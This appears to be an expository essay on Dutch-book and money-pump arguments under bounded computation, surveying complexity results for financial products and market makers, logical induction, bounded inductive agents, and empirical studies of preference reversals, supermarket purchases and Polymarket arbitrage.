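If pools average five bad loans each and the bank mixes them evenly, buyers face little risk. If it instead puts all the bad loans into one pool in six, about 8% of the securities fail, roughly 20 times as many as with even mixing.

The buyers can see which classes of loan went into which pool. With unlimited computing power, they could check every group of classes against every group of pools and notice that some classes turn up together too often. They wouldn't even need to know which classes were bad, because such a cluster almost never arises by chance. For real buyers, this check is the problem of finding an unusually dense patch in a large random network, which computer scientists believe to be intractable. (A trap as crude as the one in the table would probably stand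 out. The result is about much larger collections of securities, in which the bank can hide the cluster better.)

NP-completeness alone wouldn't be enough, because it shows only that hard cases exist, and the bank needs to be able to produce them on demand. The argument therefore depends on a further conjecture about random networks, which the short version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes as more specialised than the usual assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. If the conjecture is true, buyers in some versions of the model can't prove that the bank cheated even after they have lost the money. An honest bank also has no simple way to prove that its pools contain no trap. But Arora and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, one can design securities that resist this kind of tampering.

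This isn't a Dutch book either, because the securities might all pay. But the buyers lose money they would have kept with more computing power, and no amount of care about their own probabilities would have helped.

### Markets that price every combination

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts any bet at that price. This makes it close to the ideal target in a Dutch-book argument. When the market covers combinations of events, the program must also price a very large number of linked claims.

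A popular pricing rule, by the economist Robin Hanson, is coherent by construction. If traders hold *q_ω* tickets on outcome *ω*, the price of the next ticket is

$$p_\omega=\frac{e^{q_\omega/b}}{\sum_{\tau} e^{q_\tau/b}}$$

where *b* controls how quickly prices move. The sum at the bottom runs over every possible outcome, and a race with 20 horses has about 2.4 billion billion finishing orders. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, proved that there is no general shortcut, on standard assumptions, even if traders can bet only on a particular horse finishing in a particular position. Calculating these prices is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, which is thought to be harder than finding one.

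Coherent prices are not always hard to find. For bets on a horse's exact position, prices are coherent whenever they add up to $1 for each horse and $1 for each position, which is easy to arrange. Finding the particular coherent prices that Hanson's rule prescribes is hard. For bets on one horse beating another, the difficulty is coherence itself. In *Betting on Permutations*, Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2007) showed that matching bets of this type without risk is NP-hard. They treat this problem as equivalent to finding an arbitrage, a set of trades with a guaranteed profit.

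Yahoo ran a market of this kind, called Predictalot, on the 2010 American college basketball tournament. The tournament's 63 games had 2⁶³ possible outcomes, so Yahoo estimated prices by random sampling. Traders could have exploited the errors in these estimates. To prevent the most obvious arbitrage, the program drew one sample for the price it quoted and a new one for the price it charged. As a side effect, some traders paid significantly more or less than they expected.

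In *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016) replayed about 64,000 bets from Predictalot with three market makers. The simplest priced each team and each game separately. The second also enforced some easily checked rules. For instance, Duke and Cornell could meet only in the fifth round, so at most one of them could win five games. If a $1 ticket on Duke winning five games sold for 60 cents and the same ticket on Cornell sold for 50 cents, a trader could sell both for $1.10 and pay out at most $1. The second market maker looks for such cases and makes the profitable trade itself, which corrects the prices.

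The third market maker tried to remove all the remaining arbitrage. It looks for coherent prices close to the current ones by building up a list of possible tournament results:

1. Find the mixture of the listed results whose prices are closest to the current prices.
2. Ask a solver for one more result that would bring the mixture closer.
3. Add this result to the list and repeat.

Any mixture of possible results is coherent, for the same reason that a short list of worlds proves coherence. The second step takes the most computation, because it is NP-hard in general. With a limit of 30 minutes, the program first finished after 45 of the 63 games, when at most 262,144 outcomes remained. From then on, its forecasts for individual teams and games were more accurate than the second market maker's, with a median improvement of 38%. Until then, the prices could have contained arbitrage that the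 program had no time to find but that a trader with a faster computer might have found.

However, that trader couldn't have taken much. The taxi agent pays the same price for every trip, but these market makers change their prices after each trade, so an arbitrageur who exploits an inconsistency also removes it. Kroer and colleagues prove that the operator's total loss can't exceed a limit fixed at the start, no matter how many inconsistencies remain in the prices.

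## Theorems on bounded traders: guarantees against limited adversaries

The operator of the basketball market could lose only a limited amount because its prices moved after every trade. Other results rely on limits on the adversary. In these, an agent counts as rational if it can't be exploited by any trader limited in a specified way, such as in how many bets it can combine or how long it can compute. Relative coherence has exactly this form, so the theorems show what an agent gains by satisfying it and what satisfying it requires.

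### How much an adversary can be sure to win

Comparing traders requires a way to measure inconsistencies. Total winnings won't do, because a bookie who is sure of two cents can make $2 million by betting a hundred million times as much. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore cap the total stake at one unit and calculate the most a bettor can be sure to win. Suppose the agent's price for a $1 ticket on claim *i* is *p_i*, and the bettor buys *b_i* of these tickets (a negative number means selling). The guaranteed profit is

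$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\,\le\, 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\,(\omega_i-p_i)$$

where *ω_i* is 1 if claim *i* is true in world *ω* and 0 if it is false. The bettor chooses the best book, and we then look at the world where that book does worst.

If an agent gives probability 0.51 to both a statement and its negation, the bettor sells it half a ticket on each, collects 51 cents and pays out 50, for a guaranteed profit of one cent per unit staked.

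One cent is also the smallest change that makes the prices coherent. Lowering both to 0.50 is enough, and if both moved by less than a cent they would still add up to more than one. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof that the guaranteed profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, where distance means the largest change to any one price. The first half shows that the profit can't exceed the distance. If some coherent probabilities are within a cent of all the agent's prices, then according to those probabilities no ticket is mispriced by more than a cent. One unit of bets therefore has an expected profit of at most a cent, so it can't make more than a cent in every world. The other half, which shows that the profit can't be less than the distance, uses the minimax theorem from game theory.

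Dragonevskiy doesn't claim the result as new. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane measured incoherence by guaranteed loss in 2002, and De Bona and Finger showed in 2015 that distance-based and Dutch-book measures of incoherence coincide. The kind of distance depends on how the bets are capped. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) describes De Bona and Finger's version, in which each bet has its own cap. The largest sure loss then equals the sum of the price changes (weighted if the caps differ), which is two cents in the example.

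*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a related measure for a predictor whose current valuations differ from the ones it expects to have after an update. If the largest difference on any event is *D*, then under betting rules that limit liability, a bettor's guaranteed winnings are at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the predictor's wealth. For a difference of 25 percentage points, that is one fifth.

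Guaranteed profit also determines how wide a margin a dealer needs. If that profit is one cent, the dealer can buy for a cent less than its stated price and sell for a cent more. Some ordinary probability function then fits between its buying and selling prices, so by Walley's theorem there is no Dutch book against it.

An agent that can't reach full coherence may still benefit from getting closer. Dragonevskiy credits De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel with work on these graded benefits. Smaller guaranteed losses are one of them, and accuracy is another. Suppose an agent gives A probability 0.6 and not-A probability 0.5. The nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Moving there reduces the agent's total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if A is true, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if A is false. Dragonevskiy proves that this kind of repair reduces the total error in every possible world, even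 if the agent only removes inconsistencies within small groups of claims. So incoherence has a cost that doesn't require a bookmaker, though in this example it is tiny. (The repair can also make a single belief worse. If A is true, 0.6 was closer to the truth than 0.55.)

### Traders who can combine only a few claims

A bounded trader is an adversary limited in computing power or in how many bets it can combine. Dragonevskiy's traders can combine at most *k* claims, and only if a rule of inference links them.

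Suppose there are three lamps, each on or off. An agent will pay $1 for a $1 ticket on each of these claims: A and B differ, B and C differ, A and C differ. Any two of the claims can be true together. For example, if A and C are on and B is off, the first two are true. But all three can't be true, because three lamps can't all differ when each has only two possible states. A trader sells the agent all three tickets:

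| Lamps | Tickets that pay | Trader's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three the same | 0 | $3 |
| One different from the other two | 2 | $1 |

The trader is guaranteed a profit of $1 on three tickets, or 1/3 per unit staked. A trader who can combine only two claims has no guaranteed profit, because the prices of any two are coherent. The agent is therefore relatively coherent if its available adversaries can combine at most two bets, but open to a large sure loss if one of them can combine three. The smallest repair is to lower each price to 2/3, which is coherent if each lamp is equally likely to be the odd one out.

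Larger versions can be harder to spot. With 101 lamps in a ring, an agent might be certain that each lamp differs from the next. Any 100 of these claims are consistent, but all 101 together are inconsistent. A trader who sells all 101 tickets is sure of $1, or about a cent per ticket, so a fee of two cents per ticket would deter it. A trader can earn more per ticket when rings overlap. With five lamps, if the agent is certain that every pair differs, it will buy ten tickets, of which at most six can pay. The trader is sure of 40 cents per ticket, more than it could get from any three of the lamps alone.

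The profit a trader can guarantee never decreases as *k* increases. An agent is safe from every trader at level *k* if its prices are coherent within each linked group of up to *k* claims, taken on its own. For a fixed *k*, this condition is feasible to check, unlike full coherence.

Traders can be limited by how long an argument they can follow, as well as by how many bets they can combine. Suppose one claim implies a second, the second implies a third, and so on for 20 steps. A claim should never be cheaper than something that implies it, but the agent prices each claim a cent below the one before. A trader who compares neighbouring claims can sell one, buy the next and make a cent. A trader who knows that the first claim implies the last can sell the first, buy the last and make 20 cents. Both traders combine two claims, but the second has to know that a 20-step argument works. Dragonevskiy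 proves that these shortfalls at worst add up, so an agent that keeps the error at every step small also knows the largest possible shortfall between the first claim and the last.

### Logical induction

In the examples so far the logical links between claims were known. Often they aren't, and a bookie needs only one mathematical fact that the agent lacks. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate how demanding the ordinary probability axioms are here. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then this follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly coherent agent must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues replace this with a requirement that a computer program can meet. Their setting has four parts:

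1. Each day, the agent posts prices for tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket is worth $1 if its statement is true, and anybody can buy or sell at the posted price.
2. A slow process publishes a growing list of proven theorems. This rules out some ways of assigning "true" and "false" to the statements and leaves others open.
3. A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day, based on current and past prices. Its running time on day *n* can't grow faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.
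4. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment that is still open. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit.

A logical inductor is a set of daily prices that no such trader exploits. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. From then on it gains 50 cents a day with no risk. By day 1,000 it has made $500, and its profit can keep growing forever, so a logical inductor can't have these prices.

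This kind of exploitation differs from a Dutch book in two ways. The trader doesn't need a certain profit, only a limited risk and an unlimited possible gain. And a finite loss to the agent doesn't count as exploitation, even if it is certain. An agent that gave away a million dollars on the first day could still be a logical inductor, because changing its prices on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is one.

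### How the algorithm works

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one:

1. List every combination of a program and a polynomial time limit. Every fast trader then appears somewhere on the list. A program that exceeds its limit makes no trades that day.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than its budget under any assignment that is still open.
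3. Combine all the copies into one firm. The copy of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars has weight 1/2^(*k*+*b*). The weights shrink so quickly that the firm can't lose more than $2 in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too.
4. On day *n*, set prices at which the firm's trades can't gain more than 1/2^*n* dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Over all days, the firm makes less than $1.

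Since the firm doesn't exploit these prices, no fast trader does either.

The fourth step is the hardest. It uses a rule that raises the price of every ticket the firm wants to buy, up to $1, and lowers the price of every ticket it wants to sell, down to $0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only tickets that already cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these.

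Brouwer's theorem applies only if the firm's orders change smoothly as prices change. Without this condition, a trader could profit at any price on the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 cents or above. If its orders have to change gradually, it neither buys nor sells at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells. For a daily series of such statements, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents.

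The proof also shows how loose the guarantee is. The firm makes less than $1, and the other copies can lose at most $2 together. So the twentieth trader on the list, with a budget of $10, has a weighted gain below $3. Its actual gain is therefore below 3 × 2³⁰ dollars, or about $3.2 billion. The theorem rules out unlimited winnings, but this argument does not rule out a gain of $3 billion.

### What logical inductors learn

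Most of the useful properties are proved by describing a trader who would profit if the property failed. For instance, prices must settle, because if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The settled prices must also be coherent. If A and B can't both be true, and the price of "A or B" settles ten cents above the sum of the prices of A and B, a trader could sell "A or B", buy A and B separately, and collect ten cents every day.

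An agent could achieve coherence in the limit simply by waiting for proofs, but logical inductors also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for any particular input, though each run takes much longer than the last. After enough examples, a logical inductor will assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that the next output is 0, 1 or 2 on the day that claim comes up, perhaps centuries before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved conjectures.

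When no fast program can find a pattern in a sequence of statements, a logical inductor learns how often they are true. For example, if no fast program can predict certain very late digits of pi, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each of those digits being a 7. It is also calibrated. About 80% of the statements it assigns a probability near 80% are true, provided that proportion converges.

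In the earlier example of the lemma, a bookie profited by foreseeing that an AI's price would rise. In the long run, though, a logical inductor's price today is close to what it expects its price to be later. If a fast program could keep predicting rises, a trader could exploit them, so predictable rises have to disappear. For an agent with a very long time to learn, logical induction therefore supplies part of the bounded theory of rationality that Yudkowsky found missing.

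### Testing advice and following what works

A logical inductor posts prices but doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. In each round, an agent picks one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It can draw on a large set of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and attach a figure for the reward, called a promise. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

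- No overestimation: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

So the agent can ignore an attractive promise only if it has evidence that the hypothesis behind it is unreliable.

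Suppose that in each round the agent can take a known sum *x* or a ticket that pays 1 if some very late binary digit of pi is a 1. Standard decision theory can only recommend calculating the digit, which the agent has no time to do. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises *x*. It is never wrong, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's own estimate must eventually be at least *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. The ticket pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. With similar hypotheses that promise 0.499 and so on, the agent's estimate must approach the larger of *x* and 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it must earn that much, which requires nearly always taking the ticket when *x* is below 0.5 and the sum when *x* is above it.

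Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis can bid up to its promise, if it has enough money. The highest bidder pays its bid, controls the agent's choice and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much goes broke, but a small allowance eventually gives it another chance. In one suitable scheme, hypothesis *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Over a million rounds, these allowances total about 24 units. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, so the average overestimate is at most 0.000024 per round.

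The most relevant theorem is about safe options. If a fast program can always identify an option that pays at least some amount *L*, the agent's average reward is at least *L* in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money.

This guarantee holds even against a powerful adversary, however it sets the rewards, because the limits on computing power apply to the hypotheses and not to the adversary. For example, an adversary with a perfect copy of the agent's program might offer it a choice between a certain 0.5 and a sealed box. The box contains 1 if the adversary predicted that the agent would take the 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes the box always finds it empty, and a boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5. Similarly, if the agent can refuse every deal and can easily tell what refusing is worth, even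 a much cleverer adversary can't keep the agent's average reward below that amount. A logical inductor lacks this protection because it has to accept all trades at its posted prices.

The theory has two gaps, however. First, the agent learns to maximise only the current round's reward. An adversary could therefore offer it slightly more reward now than it would get by refusing, in return for worse options later, and the agent would learn to accept. Second, the theory takes rewards as given numbers, so it can't represent circular preferences like the taxi agent's or show that competent agents would lose them.

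### Accepting only what the agent can check

Logical inductors and agents that learn from auctions can behave very badly at first. Alessio Benavoli and several co-authors have proposed a standard that applies from the start. In the betting theories of Williams and Walley, a rational agent accepts every gamble that can't lose money and never commits itself to one that is certain to lose. Recognising these gambles is NP-hard in general. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, require the agent to accept only the ones it can efficiently recognise as safe. One of their examples is a gamble that pays

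$$4x^4+4x^3y-3x^2y^2+5y^4$$

where *x* and *y* are unknown numbers. The minus sign suggests that it could lose money. But the same expression equals

$$(2x^2+xy-2y^2)^2+(y^2+2xy)^2$$

and a sum of squares is never negative. A computer can search for this kind of rewriting efficiently. Some gambles that never lose money can't be rewritten this way, and the agent is free to refuse them.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)*, call an agent P-coherent if a polynomial-time check finds no sure loss in its commitments. Such an agent may still be committed to a sure loss that the check misses. They prove that in such cases no ordinary probabilities fit the agent's commitments, although "probabilities" that are sometimes negative do. They argue, more boldly, that quantum theory is a theory of this kind and that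 this explains its paradoxes, but the result about betting doesn't depend on these claims. Their *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (2019) constructs a similar case with two ordinary coins, which always match although no common cause can explain it.

P-coherence protects an agent from adversaries who require the same kind of quick proof before they bet. It does not protect the agent from a bookie who will offer a book because it has won in a million random tests, or from one who designed the gamble around the secret factors of a large number. The agent also misses some trades. Because it can show fewer trades to be safe, it may have to quote lower buying prices and higher selling prices than an agent with the same commitments and unlimited computing power.

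### Why the guarantees need a long run and a weaker trader

Neither logical induction nor the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues guarantees anything by a particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor and their algorithm is impractical. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could specify how an agent should best spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds it should offer today on a single unproved conjecture.

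For any one question, some very fast program has the correct answer built in. Without doing any reasoning, it would beat any agent that was still unsure. Safety from all fast programs is therefore a reasonable requirement only over an endless series of questions, which has more answers than any program can store.

The agent also has to do more computing than the programs it competes with. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent that covers every hypothesis that runs within some time limit can't itself run within that limit. The running time of their auction grows only slightly faster than the limit. The logical induction algorithm is much slower, because it simulates a growing number of traders and finds prices by brute-force search. Using a narrower class of traders would make it faster, but it would learn less and be safe from fewer adversaries.

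A trader outside the chosen class can still profit. Suppose a logical inductor prices each possible value of a late digit of pi at about ten cents, for a ticket that pays a dollar if that value is correct. A trader with enough computing power can work out the digit and buy the correct ticket, making about 90 cents each time. The agent loses this money even though its prices may be the best possible given its limited time to calculate.

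All the long-run guarantees also depend on the agent changing its behaviour after losses. An AI system that starts every conversation with the same settings and no memory of earlier ones doesn't do this. In effect, it repeats the first day of the market, when a logical inductor's prices can be anything.

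## Experiments and market data: whether inconsistent people are exploited

People can remember a loss and change their behaviour, and they violate the axioms often enough for researchers to study what happens next. The studies have used laboratory gambles, two years of supermarket purchases and millions of bets on a prediction market.

### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair (the P bet) had a higher probability of winning, and the other (the $ bet) had a bigger prize. Several experiments have used this pair:

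- P bet: 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, otherwise a loss of $1.
- $ bet: 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, otherwise a loss of $1.50.

On average the two bets are worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Subjects first chose which bet they would rather play, and later priced each bet on its own. Many who had chosen the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. If they adjust too little, they put a higher price on the $ bet because of its $16 prize, but the prize has less influence when they choose between the bets directly.

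The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit this finding. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they wrote that it worried them because, taken at face value, it suggested that no optimisation of any sort lies behind even the simplest human choices. They paid subjects according to their decisions, but the overall rate of reversals changed little.

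Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz later re-examined the existing data in *Preference Reversals* and disagreed. When the payment scheme gave subjects a reason to state their true values, choices and prices matched better, and stable preferences plus random error explained the results as well as any model could. If they are right, some reversals are noise rather than real cycles. But an adversary could still profit from the noise by making repeated offers, as with Mahtani's wavering bettors.

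### Taking money from people who reverse

In one recorded interview, a subject preferred Bet B to Bet A but valued A at 550 points and B at only 400. If the subject will buy and sell at these values, an experimenter can run a pump:

1. Sell the subject Bet A for 550 points.
2. Swap it for Bet B, which the subject prefers.
3. Buy back Bet B for 400 points.

The subject has lost 150 points and holds no bet. The interviewer first only pointed out the contradiction and suggested a lower price for A. The subject objected that this wouldn't be right, because the bet wasn't worth less. The interviewer then proposed playing the pump.

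Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (*Preference reversal and arbitrage*, 1985) and Chu and Chu (*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, 1990) studied what happens when preference reversals cost subjects money. Chu and Chu found that the reversals subsided. Experiments on other anomalies in repeated markets have often also found that the anomaly becomes rarer or less systematic as people gain experience.

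A money pump exploits the preference reversal itself, so a subject can stop the losses by pricing A lower, pricing B higher, or choosing A. Any of these protects the subject's money, whether or not it reflects what the subject wants. The subject may also remain inconsistent about bets that nobody has used against them. These are reasons to doubt some economists' conclusion that preference reversals don't matter much in repeated markets.

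People can also stop reversing their preferences without an adversary. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, let subjects watch the lotteries being played before making any decisions, and the reversals disappeared. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that playing out the gambles, even when no one was paid, was enough to make the answers fit stable preferences with random errors. The suggested reason is that subjects could keep score. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, also found fewer reversals in choice tasks than in pricing tasks, both in markets and when people decided alone.

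So being exploited is one of several ways to find out that one's prices are wrong. In all these experiments, subjects saw results and could remember them at the next decision. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about AI systems that keep no memory of earlier conversations.

### The money pump index

Supermarkets don't usually search their customers' purchases for cycles. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, worked out how much somebody could make by doing so. Suppose a household buys only coffee and cereal:

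| Month | Coffee | Cereal | Household buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June | $5 | $4 | 7 coffee, 4 cereal | $51 | $48 |
| July | $4 | $5 | 4 coffee, 7 cereal | $51 | $48 |

In June the household could have afforded July's basket with $3 to spare, so its choice suggests that it prefers June's basket. In July its choice suggests the opposite. An arbitrageur could buy each basket at the other month's prices for $48 and sell it to the household for $51, making $6 in total. The money pump index is this profit as a share of everything the household spent:

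$$\text{MPI}=\frac{p\cdot(x-x')+p'\cdot(x'-x)}{p\cdot x+p'\cdot x'}=\frac{3+3}{51+51}\approx 5.9\%$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the two baskets, *p* and *p′* are the two months' prices, and *p·x* is the cost of basket *x* at prices *p*.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to 494 households that shopped at four stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods, which gives 325 pairs of periods to compare. About 80% of the households (395) had at least one inconsistent pair, and checking cycles of three and four periods added only one more household. But the violations were small, with an average index of about 6%, or $12.80 on a typical month's food spending of $213.

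An inconsistent pair covers two periods, so it would be worth about $25 to an arbitrageur. The median number of such pairs was two, so exploiting a typical household would bring in roughly $50 over two years. The arbitrageur would also have to know future prices and store the groceries. Echenique and colleagues describe their arbitrageur as a fictional character. Relative coherence permits this kind of inconsistency because nobody available could profit from it.

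The violations may not even show inconsistency, because the data contain shelf prices and some shoppers used coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors in the recorded prices about as large as the coupon discounts, they couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was rational. The test is biased towards this result, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could reject the hypothesis for only about 5% of the violations.

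They also simulated households that divided the same budgets at random, and only three or four out of 494 violated the axioms. The random households looked far more consistent than the real ones, so satisfying the axioms is poor evidence that a household is pursuing any goal.

An arbitrageur would look for the most profitable cycle, not an average one. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same title, show that the mean and median index are computationally hard to calculate but that a computer can find the maximum efficiently. The large number of cycles would therefore give these households little protection.

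The household in the example also loses money without an arbitrageur. If it wants one basket of each kind and doesn't mind when it gets them, swapping the months would save it $6. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, establish a general connection between the amount an arbitrageur can pump from a consumer and the consumer's failure to maximise utility. (If the household's tastes changed between June and July, it made no mistake. Echenique and colleagues looked for seasonal changes in taste, for example for ice cream, and found no sign of them in the violations.)

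The small sums are a poor guide to how much could be extracted from AI systems, because copies of one model share its flaws. If a system shopped for a million households, a flaw that let someone extract $25 from each would be worth $25 million.

### When competition protects the inconsistent

Suppose you believe that eating an apple will save your life, so you would pay $10 million for one. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, points out that in a competitive market this mistake costs you nothing, because everyone pays the same price for apples. But if you believe that only apples from one farm will save you, and the farmer knows this, he could charge you up to $10 million.

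The same reasoning applies to money pumps. Laibson's example is a consumer who gives all later days half the weight of today. On day 1 the consumer wants equal amounts for days 2 and 3, and expects to want the same tomorrow. When day 2 arrives, it wants twice as much for that day as for day 3. It starts with 3, 2 and 1 units for the three days:

| Stage | One trader | Competing traders |
| --- | --- | --- |
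| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A monopolist charges the most the consumer will accept for each trade and makes a profit of about a third of a unit. Competing traders undercut one another until there is no profit left, so the consumer ends up back where it started without paying anything. If the consumer had predicted its own change of mind, even the monopolist would have gained nothing.

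Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, whatever they believe about their own future behaviour. The theorem assumes that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on consumption on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative to this assumption.

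Trading also has to be cheap. Competition can reduce a taxi fare to the cost of the ride, but a passenger who rides in circles still pays for the fuel and the driver's time. An earlier version by Yariv and Laibson (2004) includes transaction costs and concludes that Dutch books are then plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour.

This result complicates the argument that competition will make AI coherent. Competition may penalise AI systems that waste money, but the penalty is smaller when traders compete with each other to exploit them. An inconsistent system could last indefinitely in a market with enough rival traders and low enough costs.

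Competition doesn't protect people from every bad trade, though. Laibson describes a consumer who starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three days and trades at fair prices to 3, 2 and 1. No trader profits and the total is unchanged, but on each of the three days the consumer prefers the original amounts.

Competition also fails to protect customers who overlook part of the price. Laibson found a printer for $29.99 whose ink would cost $2,400 over four years of ordinary use. A bank may likewise lose money on its accounts and make it back through fees that naive customers don't foresee. An honest rival has no reason to explain those fees, because customers who understood them would do best to stay with the first bank and avoid the fees. This is exploitation only in the broad sense, because the customers' preferences may be consistent.

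In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008) study people who ask one previous buyer of a lottery how it turned out, and buy if that person did well. Suppose a $10 ticket pays $11 half the time and nothing otherwise. Half the people who ask will find a winner and pay $10 for a ticket worth $5.50 on average. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such buyers through speculation in a worthless asset. This doesn't contradict Laibson and Yariv, whose consumers may be wrong about their own future choices but don't misjudge an asset because of a single success.

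### Arbitrage in prediction markets

On Polymarket, a large online prediction market, traders buy and sell "yes" and "no" tickets on future events. A ticket pays $1 if it is correct. If exactly one candidate can win an election, the "yes" tickets on all the candidates should cost $1 in total, and anybody who can buy the set for 95 cents has found a Dutch book.

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made $39.6 million from such inconsistencies on markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025:

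| Source of the profit | Estimated profit |
| --- | --- |
| "Yes" and "no" on the same outcome | $10.6 million |
| Several outcomes of the same event | $29.0 million |
| Two logically linked markets | $0.1 million |

The most successful account made about $2 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total. Links between markets were hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to screen 46,360 pairs of election markets and kept 13 after checking its answers by hand.

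These estimates are probably too high if arbitrage means a guaranteed profit. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each trader's purchases over roughly an hour and let traders leave out unlikely outcomes. Someone who bought "yes" at 10:00 and "no" at 10:30, after the price had moved, would count as an arbitrageur despite taking a risk in between.

In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) used stricter rules and found only $291,424 for the same period. They left out trades on a single outcome, because Polymarket automatically treats an offer to buy "yes" at 40 cents as an offer to sell "no" at 60 cents. When they checked this over a week in May 2026, they found 20 mismatches in 308 million messages, which they attributed to the data feed. Across all their data, they estimated a profit of $1.12 million.

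Their most useful comparison depends on one of Polymarket's exchange rules. Suppose A, B and C are the only candidates. A "no" ticket on A plus a "no" ticket on B pays $1 if either of them wins and $2 if C wins, the same as $1 plus a "yes" ticket on C. Polymarket lets traders exchange the two "no" tickets for $1 and the "yes" ticket immediately. If the "no" tickets cost 60 and 70 cents and "yes" on C sells for 35 cents, a trader pays $1.30 and gets back $1.35 within seconds. Polymarket offers no exchange in the opposite direction, so a trader who finds the opposite error usually has to tie up money until the event is over.

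In samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues counted 36 episodes of mispricing in the direction with instant exchange and 2,098 in the other. Both kinds violate the same arithmetic on the same website. Relative coherence predicts that inconsistencies will be rarer where traders can profit from them quickly, and the counts fit that prediction, although the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Of 624 episodes whose duration the study examined, 366 lasted more than 50 minutes.

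The median profit from an exchange has also shrunk. It was about $1 until July 2024, about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and about 8 cents by early 2026. Gebele and colleagues think more competition is a likely reason, although changes in the mix of markets may also have contributed.

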